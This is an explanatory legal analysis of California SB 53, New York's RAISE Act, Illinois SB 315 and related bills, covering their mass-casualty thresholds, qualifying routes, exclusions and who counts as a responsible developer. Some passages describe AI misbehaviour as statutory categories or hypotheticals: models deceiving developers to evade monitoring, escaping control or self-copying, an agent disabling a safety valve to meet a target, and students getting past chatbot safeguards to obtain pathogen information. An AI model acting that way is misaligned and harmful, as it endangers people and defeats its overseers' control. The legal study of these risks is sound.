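# Laws on AI systems that cause mass casualties: thresholds, responsible parties and liability

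## What is a mass-casualty provision, and which AI laws contain one?

A mass-casualty provision is a clause in a law or bill whose effect depends on whether an AI system has caused, or could cause, many deaths or serious injuries. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law with such a clause since September 2025, and a bill before the US Congress also contains one. All four texts set nearly the same threshold, which is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage.

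None of the three state laws makes anyone pay when AI causes mass deaths. They use the number of victims mainly to define a risk that AI companies must look for, plan against and report on.

The other two laws closely follow California's SB 53. Its full text, held in the AI legislation database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to harm on that scale by one of several listed routes. A large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. If the harm occurs, the developer must report it as a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Critical safety incidents also include much smaller events, such as loss of control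 over a model that injures one person. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also qualify, even if nobody is hurt.

The statute also lists the violations for which a large developer can be fined: failing to publish or send a required document, making a misleading statement about its risks, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own framework. The list does not include causing more than 50 deaths. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat those grounds and allow up to $3 million for later violations. Illinois adds a fifth ground, missing an audit.

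The three statutes do not create a new claim for compensation, but the families of the dead keep any claims they already had. All three include nearly the same sentence, which provides that the new duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law".

### Five legal devices

A legislature can attach a casualty threshold to quite different kinds of rule, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

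- A duty to disclose obliges a company to publish or report what it knows about a risk. SB 53 is the model.
- A ban on deployment forbids the release of a model that is too dangerous. SB 1047, a Californian bill of 2024, would have forbidden a developer to release a model with an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", the bill's term for large-scale harm.
- A liability rule settles who must pay the victims, and on what proof. A statute under which a developer paid for every death its model caused, however careful it had been, would be a liability rule.
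- A liability shield protects a defendant that meets stated conditions. Illinois SB 3444 would have given AI developers one for critical harms.
- A power to halt lets an official stop a model. Under the federal FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

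Actual legislation mixes these types of provision. New York and Illinois both forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This is formally a ban, but a developer complies by filing the statement and paying its share of the administrative costs, whatever its model can do. The FRONTIER Act combines a power to halt with disclosure duties much like California's.

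These provisions also take effect at different times. Disclosure duties, bans and halting powers apply before anyone is hurt, at least in principle. A liability rule makes a company pay only after harm occurs, though the prospect of paying may change what the company does beforehand. A liability shield matters only where ordinary law would otherwise have made the developer pay, so judging how much SB 3444 would have taken from victims requires knowing what they could have recovered without it.

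### The legal terms

A bill is a proposed law. It becomes a statute when both chambers of the legislature pass it and the governor (or, for a federal bill, the president) signs it, or when the legislature overrides a veto. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. She had made her signature conditional on further changes, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one. Commentary from 2025 on "the RAISE Act" may therefore describe rules that New York no longer has.

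To illustrate the remaining terms, suppose a model acting without supervision carries out a cyberattack on a hospital network, and 60 patients die.

A civil penalty is money the developer would owe the state for breaking a statute, for instance by failing to report the attack. Damages are money a court would order the developer to pay the patients' families. Illinois puts its penalties into a fund of the attorney general's office, so even a maximum penalty would not by itself give the families any money.

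To win damages, the families would usually have to prove that the developer was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care. Evidence that it released the model after its own tests had produced similar attacks would help them considerably. Under strict liability, they would not have to prove negligence, because the defendant pays for the harm even if it was careful. American courts apply strict liability to some defective products and some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting.

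Under either standard, the families must also prove causation, a sufficiently close link between what the developer did and the deaths. This could well be the hardest part, because a user may have given the model its instructions, another company may have built the software through which it reached the network, or the hospital may have neglected its own security. The New York State Senate text expressly leaves a large developer free to argue that some other person or factor was responsible.

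A statute that creates a private right of action lets injured people sue under it themselves. The New York and Illinois laws both state that they create none. California's SB 53 has much the same effect because only the attorney general can sue for its civil penalties, although it does allow private suits by one group, employees in safety roles whom a developer punishes for reporting a danger. The hospital families can still sue for negligence under any of these laws, but they cannot sue simply because the developer broke SB 53.

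### Why the laws count computing operations

The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act cover only "frontier models", which they identify by training compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations computers perform to fit a model's numerical parameters to its training data. Legislators use it because it tends to rise with a model's abilities and because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested them.

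The threshold is 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at a tenth of that, 10^25, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The same article reports that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 in mid-2026 and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

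Compute is a rough proxy for danger. California's legislators acknowledged this in the opening findings of SB 53, where they wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation. Until the state passes it, a model below the act's compute threshold could contribute to hundreds of deaths without triggering the act's duty to report.

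### The main instruments and their status

Of the instruments below, only SB 53 is in force in December 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which describes the vetoed SB 1047 as a stricter version of the same law.

| Instrument | Device | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
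|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Duty to disclose | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act as amended | Duty to disclose | Same as SB 53 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Duty to disclose, with a yearly outside audit | Same as SB 53 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 |
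| California SB 1047 | Ban on deployment, with safety duties | "Critical harm" | Dead: the governor vetoed it in 2024 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Liability shield | "Critical harm" | Not enacted |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Duty to disclose; power to halt | Same figures as SB 53 | Bill; went to House committees on 23 July 2026 |

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives its effective date as 1 January 2027, which is correct for most of the act. But another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, notes that the act takes effect in two stages, and the duty to have a framework and the audit requirements begin in January 2028. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) misstates the property damage threshold as $1 million, when the enrolled text sets it at $1 billion.

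California is still changing its AI safety policy. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The Governor of California's press release of 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. Mandatory standards would go beyond SB 53, which lets each developer set its own risk thresholds.

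Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) borrows most of its definition of catastrophic risk from California. The bill was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It also contains a preemption clause, under which federal law would displace state law. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. If Congress passed the bill in that form, the laws in the first three rows of the table could lose much of their force.

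### Other states

The threshold of 50 also appears in bills outside the three states that enacted it. Besides Illinois, the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* lists Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah as states where legislators introduced bills on catastrophic risks from AI models in the 2026 session. Massachusetts S. 2630 reproduces California's text, while most of the others add provisions of their own. The other bills are Michigan HB 4668, Nebraska LB 1083, Tennessee HB 1898 and Utah HB 286, according to the *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker*.

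Michigan's bill is of an older kind that requires less of developers. In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared it with the California and New York bills of the time, which then set their thresholds at 100 deaths, and found that Michigan's did not require developers to report incidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), nonetheless groups the Michigan and Massachusetts bills with the three enacted laws as signs of an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks.

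Connecticut's legislature adopted SB 5, which regulates developers of frontier models among other things, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*. But the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*, published in October 2026, named only California, New York and Illinois as having enacted oversight laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It seems safer on this evidence not to count Connecticut as a fourth state with a mass-casualty provision.

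Laws in three states may be enough to affect AI developers nationwide. Legislators quoted by WTOP News estimate that these states have roughly 20% of the US population but 40% of the country's AI market, and a developer can't easily write a separate safety framework for each state.

### Has any incident reached the threshold?

No AI incident on the public record appears to have passed the threshold. Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, came closest to claiming that one had. At the signing, he said that the harms were not theoretical, and cited "the first AI-inspired mass shooting" and the use of AI systems to attack a municipal water and drainage utility. He did not say that either incident had passed the threshold, and WTOP's report includes no casualty figures for them.

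Both examples might not meet the definition even if the toll had been far higher. A person who shoots others after talking to a chatbot still acts on his own decision, which probably fits none of the routes to harm listed in the statutes. The statutes do list cyberattacks, but only where the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, so the water utility case would depend on how closely someone was directing the system.

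Official records will not settle the matter quickly. Incident reports to all three states are exempt from public-records requests, and the anonymised summaries start in January 2027 in California, January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois. The public would almost certainly learn of an event that killed more than 50 people, but might not learn that a model played a part in it.

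## How many deaths count, and by what route must they occur?

To meet the definition in California's SB 53, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without human supervision, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Deaths that happen in any other way do not count. If 500 patients died because hospitals relied on a model that recommended the wrong dose of a drug, the event would probably fall outside the definition.

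New York and Illinois modelled their definitions on California's, so doubts about the Californian wording matter in all three states.

### The definition clause by clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as signed by Governor Newsom, defines a catastrophic risk mainly as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will "materially contribute to" the casualties or the property damage. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which a model takes one of the three routes.

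This describes a risk rather than an event, so a developer has duties before anyone is hurt. The act sets no minimum probability for a "foreseeable and material" risk. In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position would have anticipated it, and material if it is large enough to affect a decision. It is unclear whether a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic qualifies. The developer makes the first judgement, because its frontier AI framework must describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

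The word "foreseeable" could lead to disputes after a disaster. Suppose 60 people die because a model behaved in a way that nobody had predicted. Its developer might argue that the risk was unforeseeable, so it was never a "catastrophic risk" under the statute and the company had nothing to report under that heading. A court would probably resist this argument for familiar dangers, since the Legislature's findings at the start of the act already name AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The argument would be stronger for a new kind of failure.

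The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, complained that the definition lacked objective thresholds and left whistleblowers and regulators to interpret it subjectively. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill as amended on 5 September, reproduces its letter. Part of the letter objects to wording that is not in the enacted definition, such as harm that a model is "materially likely" to cause, but the complaint about vagueness applies equally to the word "material".

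The words "development, storage, use, or deployment" cover nearly everything a company does with a model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so the word "use" adds models that a company runs only internally. "Storage" matters in cases of theft. If criminals copy an unreleased model from a company's servers and use it to help build a weapon, the way the company stored the model may have contributed to the deaths.

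A model can "materially contribute" to deaths without being their main cause, but the act does not define how much contribution is enough. A hard case would be a terrorist group with its own chemists that uses a model to finish its work in three weeks instead of three months. SB 1047 covered harms "caused or materially enabled" by a model, and a model that only speeds up an attack arguably contributes to it without enabling it.

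The $1 billion alternative requires no casualties. Property can be tangible or intangible, so the destruction of valuable data could qualify. But *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 11 September, notes that a fall in the value of shares does not. A cyberattack that cut a company's market value by $5 billion would have to do more than $1 billion of other damage to meet this threshold.

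### Counting the casualties

The definition refers to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", so the threshold is 51. *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, Johnson's CalMatters summary of the bill, incorrectly gives it as 50 or more.

Deaths and serious injuries almost certainly count together. The phrases "death of" and "serious injury to" share the object "more than 50 people", so each victim need only have suffered one or the other, and 30 deaths plus 21 serious injuries would be enough. Official summaries leave out serious injuries. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) describes catastrophic risks as "events causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", and the Assembly's analysts used similar wording. A reader relying on these summaries would wrongly conclude that an attack that killed 10 people and maimed 200 falls below the casualty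 threshold.

The act does not define "serious injury". Elsewhere it uses "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury", so a lawyer could argue that plain "serious injury" includes severe psychiatric harm, though the difference may just be loose drafting. For physical harm, a court might borrow the California Penal Code's definition of "serious bodily injury", which includes concussion, a broken bone and loss of consciousness. Under that definition, a chemical attack that knocked out 51 people would meet the threshold even if they all recovered.

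A more consequential doubt is whether "arising from a single incident" applies to the deaths as well as the property damage, since the phrase comes straight after the words about property. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) splits the definition into (a) the casualties and (b) the property damage "arising from a single incident", which seems to tie the phrase to property alone. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection applied it to both. After listing the two kinds of harm, they wrote, "Such harm must arise from a single incident".

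The staff's reading is better. American courts often apply a qualifying phrase only to the words nearest to it, but if they did so here, the three routes would not apply to deaths either, because the routes are part of the same phrase. Any 51 deaths to which a model materially contributed would then count, including those of the patients who received the wrong dose, while a loss of $1 billion would count only if it occurred by a listed route. It is hard to see why legislators would have wanted that.

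The law still leaves open what counts as one incident. The July 2025 draft covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the enacted text keeps only "single incident". Courts often treat such deletions as deliberate, so a developer would have a good argument that the harm from separate attacks cannot be added together to reach the threshold.

### The three routes

Under the weapons route, a human can plan and carry out the killing. The model only has to give "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapon. The act does not define "expert-level" or specify whether help with one difficult step qualifies. This route does not cover conventional weapons, so it excludes a model that designs a truck bomb for a terrorist. The second route also excludes that model if the terrorist is directing the attack.

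The second route requires the model to act "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Its conduct must also be a cyberattack or something that would constitute murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Manslaughter, the crime that covers many careless killings, is not on the list. The hospital example at the start of the section therefore probably doesn't qualify, because an unsupervised model that prescribes a fatal dose by mistake has not done something that would be murder if a doctor did it.

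The comparison with human crimes is awkward because murder depends on the killer's state of mind, and the law does not recognise one in a model. To apply the clause, a court would have to imagine a person performing the same acts and decide what that person intended. If an agent managing a chemical plant disabled a safety valve to meet a production target and the escaping gas killed 70 people, the court's decision would depend on whether the imagined person knew of the danger when disabling the valve.

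The third route applies when a model evades the control of its developer or user, whether or not the harm that follows would have been a crime. The agent at the chemical plant might qualify if its operators had ordered it to leave the valve alone. The act does not define "evading", which could cover both a model that ignores one instruction and a model that copies itself to an outside server. The Chamber of Progress objected that companies could face investigation over assumptions about what a model might do.

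Legislators narrowed the routes considerably during the summer of 2025. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an earlier staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarises the July draft. Under that draft, a model could qualify by conducting or assisting in a cyberattack, or by committing any "serious or violent felony" with "limited" human intervention. At the committee's hearing on 16 July, the California Chamber of Commerce asked for simpler and narrower definitions, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The enacted text drops assistance with cyberattacks, shortens the list of crimes, and requires that there be no meaningful human oversight. The definition therefore excludes a criminal gang's use of a model for hacking if the gang checks the model's work.

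The reasoning behind the routes is easier to find than the reasoning behind the number. Assembly staff relied on the idea of "marginal risk", which they took from the expert group that Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047. The group advised policymakers to focus on risks beyond those society is used to from earlier technologies, such as search engines. In the staff's view, each of the three routes involves something that used to require an expert. A search engine can point someone to articles about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can put the information together and guide the person through making a pathogen.

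Their evidence for the weapons route was weaker than it looks. They cited a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students got past chatbots' safeguards within an hour and obtained the names of four potential pandemic pathogens, methods for making them, and companies that might sell the necessary DNA without screening the order. The exercise did not show that a novice could do the laboratory work. They also cited researchers who in 2022 altered a drug-discovery system to seek out toxic molecules, after which it proposed 40,000 potential chemical weapons in six hours. SB 53 would not have applied to that system, because it was a specialised tool and the act covers only general-purpose models.

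### What the definition excludes

Three exclusions follow the routes. The first excludes risks from information that a model outputs if the information is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". A developer could point to a textbook but not to a competitor's chatbot, which is also a foundation model. It is harder to say whether a protocol that a model assembles from 40 scientific papers is "substantially similar" to those papers. The staff's comparison with search engines suggests that it isn't, because the staff regarded the assembling as the new danger.

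The second exclusion covers "lawful activity of the federal government", but not the activity of state police forces or foreign armies. The third excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. This adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution, but it may reassure developers whose models run inside other companies' products.

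The exclusions for public information and federal activity, and the rule about share values, were late additions. In September the committee's staff listed them among the changes that had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

### The lower threshold for critical safety incidents

A developer may have to report an event with a single victim. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and only one of them, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, depends directly on the figure of 50. Loss of control of a frontier model and unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters needed to run a copy) both qualify if they cause any death or bodily injury. The injury need not be serious, and the three routes and three exclusions do not apply to these two kinds.

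The fourth kind, a model's deception of its own developer, requires no victim, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The figure of 50 is still relevant because, to apply that phrase, a developer has to judge whether the deception makes a mass-casualty event more likely.

The July draft also set a lower bar for reporting. It made any theft of model weights reportable, even if no one was harmed, as well as a loss of control that only damaged property. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* quoted people from two organisations that supported the bill on why theft is dangerous in itself. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, said that someone with full control of a stolen model could remove its safeguards through training.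 Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute argued that the theft is itself the warning sign because it would lead to the injuries. She preferred the RAISE Act as passed, which made an incident reportable if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

Tsalidis seems right on the practical point. A company usually learns of a break-in long before anyone could trace a death to the stolen copy, and in many cases nobody ever would. By the time California's reporting duty applied, the report would do little to prevent the first injury.

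The same gap affects weapons. Committee staff gave "the detection that their model helped develop a bioweapon" as an example of a critical incident that a developer would have to report to the police. But a weapon that nobody has released has caused no harm, so it is hard to see which of the four kinds of incident this would be, unless the model had also escaped control and hurt someone or deceived its developer. The staff thought the bill covered this example, but the text doesn't clearly do so.

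### How the wording compares

New York's RAISE Act had a threshold of 100 when it passed, but the March 2026 amendment replaced that figure with California's. Sources that give 100 are probably describing the act as passed.

| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Property damage | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million, except for weapons | Weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes with limited human oversight; other harms of comparable severity |
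| RAISE Act as passed | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Weapons; crimes with no meaningful human intervention |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100, in a single incident, scheme or course of conduct | More than $1 billion | Weapons; conducting or assisting a cyberattack; crimes with limited human intervention; evading control |
| SB 53 as enacted | More than 50, in a single incident | More than $1 billion | Weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks or listed crimes; evading control |
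| RAISE Act as amended | More than 50, in a single incident | More than $1 billion | Modelled on SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 50, in a single incident | More than $1 billion | Modelled on SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 3444 (not enacted) | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Close to the RAISE Act as passed |

SB 1047 was the broadest and least precise of these texts. It left courts to decide how many deaths make "mass casualties", and its last route would have covered unforeseen harms of similar gravity. It also referred to a "series of cyberattacks", so several connected attacks could have counted together. The RAISE Act as passed had a higher death threshold than SB 53 but no single-incident limit, so deaths in separate events could in principle have been added together. Neither SB 1047 nor the RAISE Act as passed listed evasion of control as a separate route.

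### From 100 to 50

California's draft still set the threshold at 100 in July 2025, when MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) described the newly expanded bill. The enacted text lowered it to 50. Very little on the public record explains the change.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, had questioned the higher figure in a hearing. According to the San Francisco Public Press, she told the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that they both believed every life was sacred. "I don't know where you'd get a hundred?" she said. "That seems like a lot." Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the newspaper that officials had to make AI companies understand the consequences of large-scale events, and that "We had to pick a number." When reporters asked Wiener's office to explain the late amendments, a spokesperson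 said it could not.

Even the date of the change is uncertain. The Public Press dates it to the amendments of 5 September, but LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records an earlier set on 2 September. The staff analysis of that earlier version, the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), already refers to more than 50 deaths. The lower figure was therefore probably introduced in the 2 September amendments, which followed the Appropriations Committee's vote of 29 August. That committee decides behind closed doors whether hundreds of bills advance, which might explain why no record of the reasons survives.

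Bauer-Kahan's objection is the most likely cause, though nobody involved has confirmed it. The record contains no calculation, and no official has cited a study, an estimate of how many people an AI-enabled attack would kill, or a comparable figure from another law.

Halving the number of victims required broadened the definition, while nearly every other amendment narrowed it. The other changes probably matter more. A supervised cyberattack that kills 500 people would have counted under the July draft but no longer does, whereas the lower number affects only events with 51 to 100 victims.

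### Six cases

The cases below apply SB 53 as enacted. Each assumes that the model exceeds the act's compute threshold.

Suppose sixty people die from a pathogen that a small group made with a model's help. The drafters had this case in mind, and it probably qualifies. The weapons route covers assistance to human attackers, so the group's decision to kill does not break the causal link between the model and the deaths. The developer's best defences would be that the model's help fell short of an expert's or that the group could have found the same information in a textbook. The developer might also argue that deaths spread over several weeks and different cities were not a "single incident". That argument is weak if all the victims caught the disease from one release, since the release would naturally count as the incident.

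If the same pathogen killed 49 people, the deaths alone would not meet the threshold. Two survivors with serious injuries would bring the total to 51, however, and an outbreak that kills 49 people will nearly always leave more than two others gravely ill. A building collapse could conceivably kill 49 people without badly hurting anyone else, and it would then miss the threshold unless the property damage were enormous. Even if the pathogen's toll fell short, an attorney general might argue that the developer had to report the deaths, because a pathogen that could have killed thousands was a catastrophic risk and the deaths were "harm resulting from the materialization" of that risk. The more natural reading is that the risk materialises only when there are more than 50 casualties, but the wording does not rule out the attorney general's reading.

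If an unsupervised agent released gas in two cities on the same morning under one plan, killing 40 people in each, a court could reasonably treat the attacks as a single incident. If they were a month apart, the deletion of "scheme, or course of conduct" would count heavily against adding the deaths together. If each attack also caused 11 serious injuries, each would qualify on its own and the deaths would not need to be combined. If the agent had escaped its developer's control, the first death would already have made the attack reportable.

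If an unsupervised agent attacked a hospital network and 60 patients died, the second route could apply, because it explicitly covers cyberattacks. It is unclear, however, how much a person can do before human intervention becomes "meaningful". A criminal might tell the agent to shut down a particular hospital and then leave it to work alone. That case probably qualifies, because the requirement concerns the agent's conduct while it acts, but a developer could argue that choosing the target is the most meaningful intervention there is. If the criminal instead approved each step, the attack would fall outside the second route and most likely outside the definition, even with the same 60 deaths. The number of deaths could also be hard to prove, because some patients in intensive care would have died anyway, and the developer would dispute which deaths resulted from the loss of the hospital's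 computers.

If hundreds of people killed themselves over two years after long conversations with the same chatbot, would their deaths count? Wiener faced a version of this question on 11 September, when Assembly member Diane Dixon asked him about the worst scenarios he envisioned. He mentioned models that had tried to get children to commit suicide, and called this catastrophic for the family. "It may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill," he added, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

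It very probably does not, because separate deaths in separate homes are not a single incident in the ordinary sense. The deaths also lack a qualifying route, since California treats encouraging a suicide as a separate crime from murder and the second route doesn't mention it. Restoring "course of conduct" would remove the single-incident problem but would not supply a route. The families' best argument would use the lower threshold. If the chatbot had persistently broken its developer's own safety rules, someone might call that a loss of control, and then a single death would be enough for a report. But a model that does harm by doing what its developer trained it to do, such as agreeing with the user, is not obviously out of control.

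In the final example, a federal military operation that uses a frontier model kills 80 people. If the operation is lawful, the deaths do not count because of the exclusion for federal activity. The exclusion depends on the activity that creates the risk, so it protects the developer as well as the government. Most such operations would not fall under any of the routes anyway, because officers supervise them and the weapons are conventional. The exclusion would matter more if the model selected and struck targets by itself. It does not cover an unlawful strike, though a state attorney general would need to persuade a court to rule on the legality of a federal operation. It arguably also does not cover a strike that the model carried out after evading its operators' control, because the government did not choose that strike.

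### Does the number mark an acceptable death toll?

Bauer-Kahan's remark about a hundred deaths expresses an unease that would remain with a lower number. If the law defines a catastrophe as 51 or more deaths, it can look as though the state has decided that 50 are tolerable. The San Francisco Public Press divided the act's maximum fine of $1 million by 50 victims and got $20,000 per life.

That calculation is mistaken because the fine is for breaching the act's publishing, reporting and framework duties, not for causing deaths. A developer that met all of those duties would owe no fine even after 5,000 deaths. The usual reply to the objection builds on Wiener's statement in the July hearing that the bill is about transparency, not liability. The number determines which risks a company must have a published plan for. It does not permit anything, and the family of a single victim has the same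 right to sue as before.

The reply is legally correct. The exact number also rarely affects decisions made before an event. A developer assessing whether its model could help someone make a pathogen cannot predict whether 45 or 55 people would die, and a model that could provide such help would threaten far more lives than that. The exact number matters mainly after an event, when someone has to decide whether the developer must report it. The lower threshold for loss of control means that some smaller cases must be reported too.

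The objection is still partly right, because the act requires no plan for risks that would kill 20 people at a time, however often they might do so. Companies with limited safety staff may put their effort where the law requires it, and over several years the smaller accidents could kill more people than the catastrophes. A threshold of 10 deaths would cover some of these accidents. It would not cover the hospital patients or the suicides, because the act excludes deaths that occur by those routes, whatever their number.

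The objection is much stronger against a threshold in a liability shield. Under SB 53, a higher death toll can only add to a developer's duties. Under SB 3444, a developer that met the bill's conditions would have gained protection once the harm was large enough, so it could have been liable if 99 people died but protected if 100 did.

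## Who is the responsible party?

Under all three enacted laws, the responsible party is the developer, the company that trained the model. It has duties only if the training took more than 10^26 computing operations. It has the full set of duties, with fines for breaking them, only if its corporate group also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A hospital that installs the model, a software firm that builds a product on it and a criminal who misuses it have no duties under these laws, even if one of them contributed far more to the deaths than the developer did.

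### Frontier developers and large frontier developers

SB 53, in the text that AGORA reproduces, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. The definition includes computing power a developer "intends to use", so a company that plans to use more than 10^26 operations in a training run is a frontier developer from the day the run starts. Nothing in the definition ends that status when the company retires the model.

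A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it.

| Under SB 53 | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
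| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Let safety staff report dangers without punishment | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Run an anonymous reporting channel for safety staff | No | Yes |
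| Face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The last row weakens several of the others. If a developer with $400 million in revenue loses control of a model, someone dies, and the company conceals it, the company has broken the act, but the penalty clause names only large frontier developers. The attorney general might instead try California's general unfair competition law, which lets the state sue over business practices that violate other statutes. The company would reply that the Legislature chose whom to penalise and did not include it.

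The duty to protect staff has more force against smaller developers than the act's other duties do, because an employee can sue over retaliation whatever the company's revenue. It also covers more models. The whistleblower chapter's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from any general-purpose model, so an employee of a frontier developer can report a danger from one of its models that is below the compute threshold. The act encourages the company to report an incident that involves only such a model, but doesn't require it to.

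### How to count the operations

The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and a score for each attempt guides the changes to its parameters.

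Suppose a company called Alder trains a general-purpose model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes it. An unrelated company, Birch, then adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The total is

9 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^25 = 11 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26,

which is 10% above the threshold. If Alder had done both stages itself, it would clearly be a frontier developer. The counting rule exists for this case, since a developer could otherwise stop its first run just short of 10^26 and do the rest under another name.

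With two companies, Birch's version still appears to be a frontier model, because the rule adds the computing used for later work to that of the original run, regardless of who did them. It is much less clear whether either company is its frontier developer. The Californian definition requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold. Alder used 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, and never intended to use more. Birch trained the final version but used only a fifth of the threshold amount. On this reading, nobody has duties under the act for this model, even though the act covers it.

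Birch's opponents would point out that the definition refers back to the counting rule, which includes the original run. Alder's operations would then count toward Birch's total and make Birch a frontier developer. But the same argument would apply to a company that made a small change to a model already over the threshold. A clinic that fine-tuned such a model on its own records would have to publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents, unless its change was too slight to be "material". The Legislature probably didn't intend that, so Birch has the better argument in California.

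New York's wording is the same on this point, but the Illinois General Assembly dropped the words about what the person has used. Its definition covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", which could refer to all the computing power used over the model's history. Birch might therefore be a frontier developer only under Illinois law.

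If Alder and Birch had planned the two stages together, the New York and Illinois laws would be more likely to cover them, because both define "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert. The pair could count as a single developer that used 1.1 × 10^26 operations. SB 53 has no such definition. It combines affiliates only for revenue, so a group could try to stay under the compute threshold by splitting the training between two subsidiaries. A Californian court would have reason to reject this, because the act requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes.

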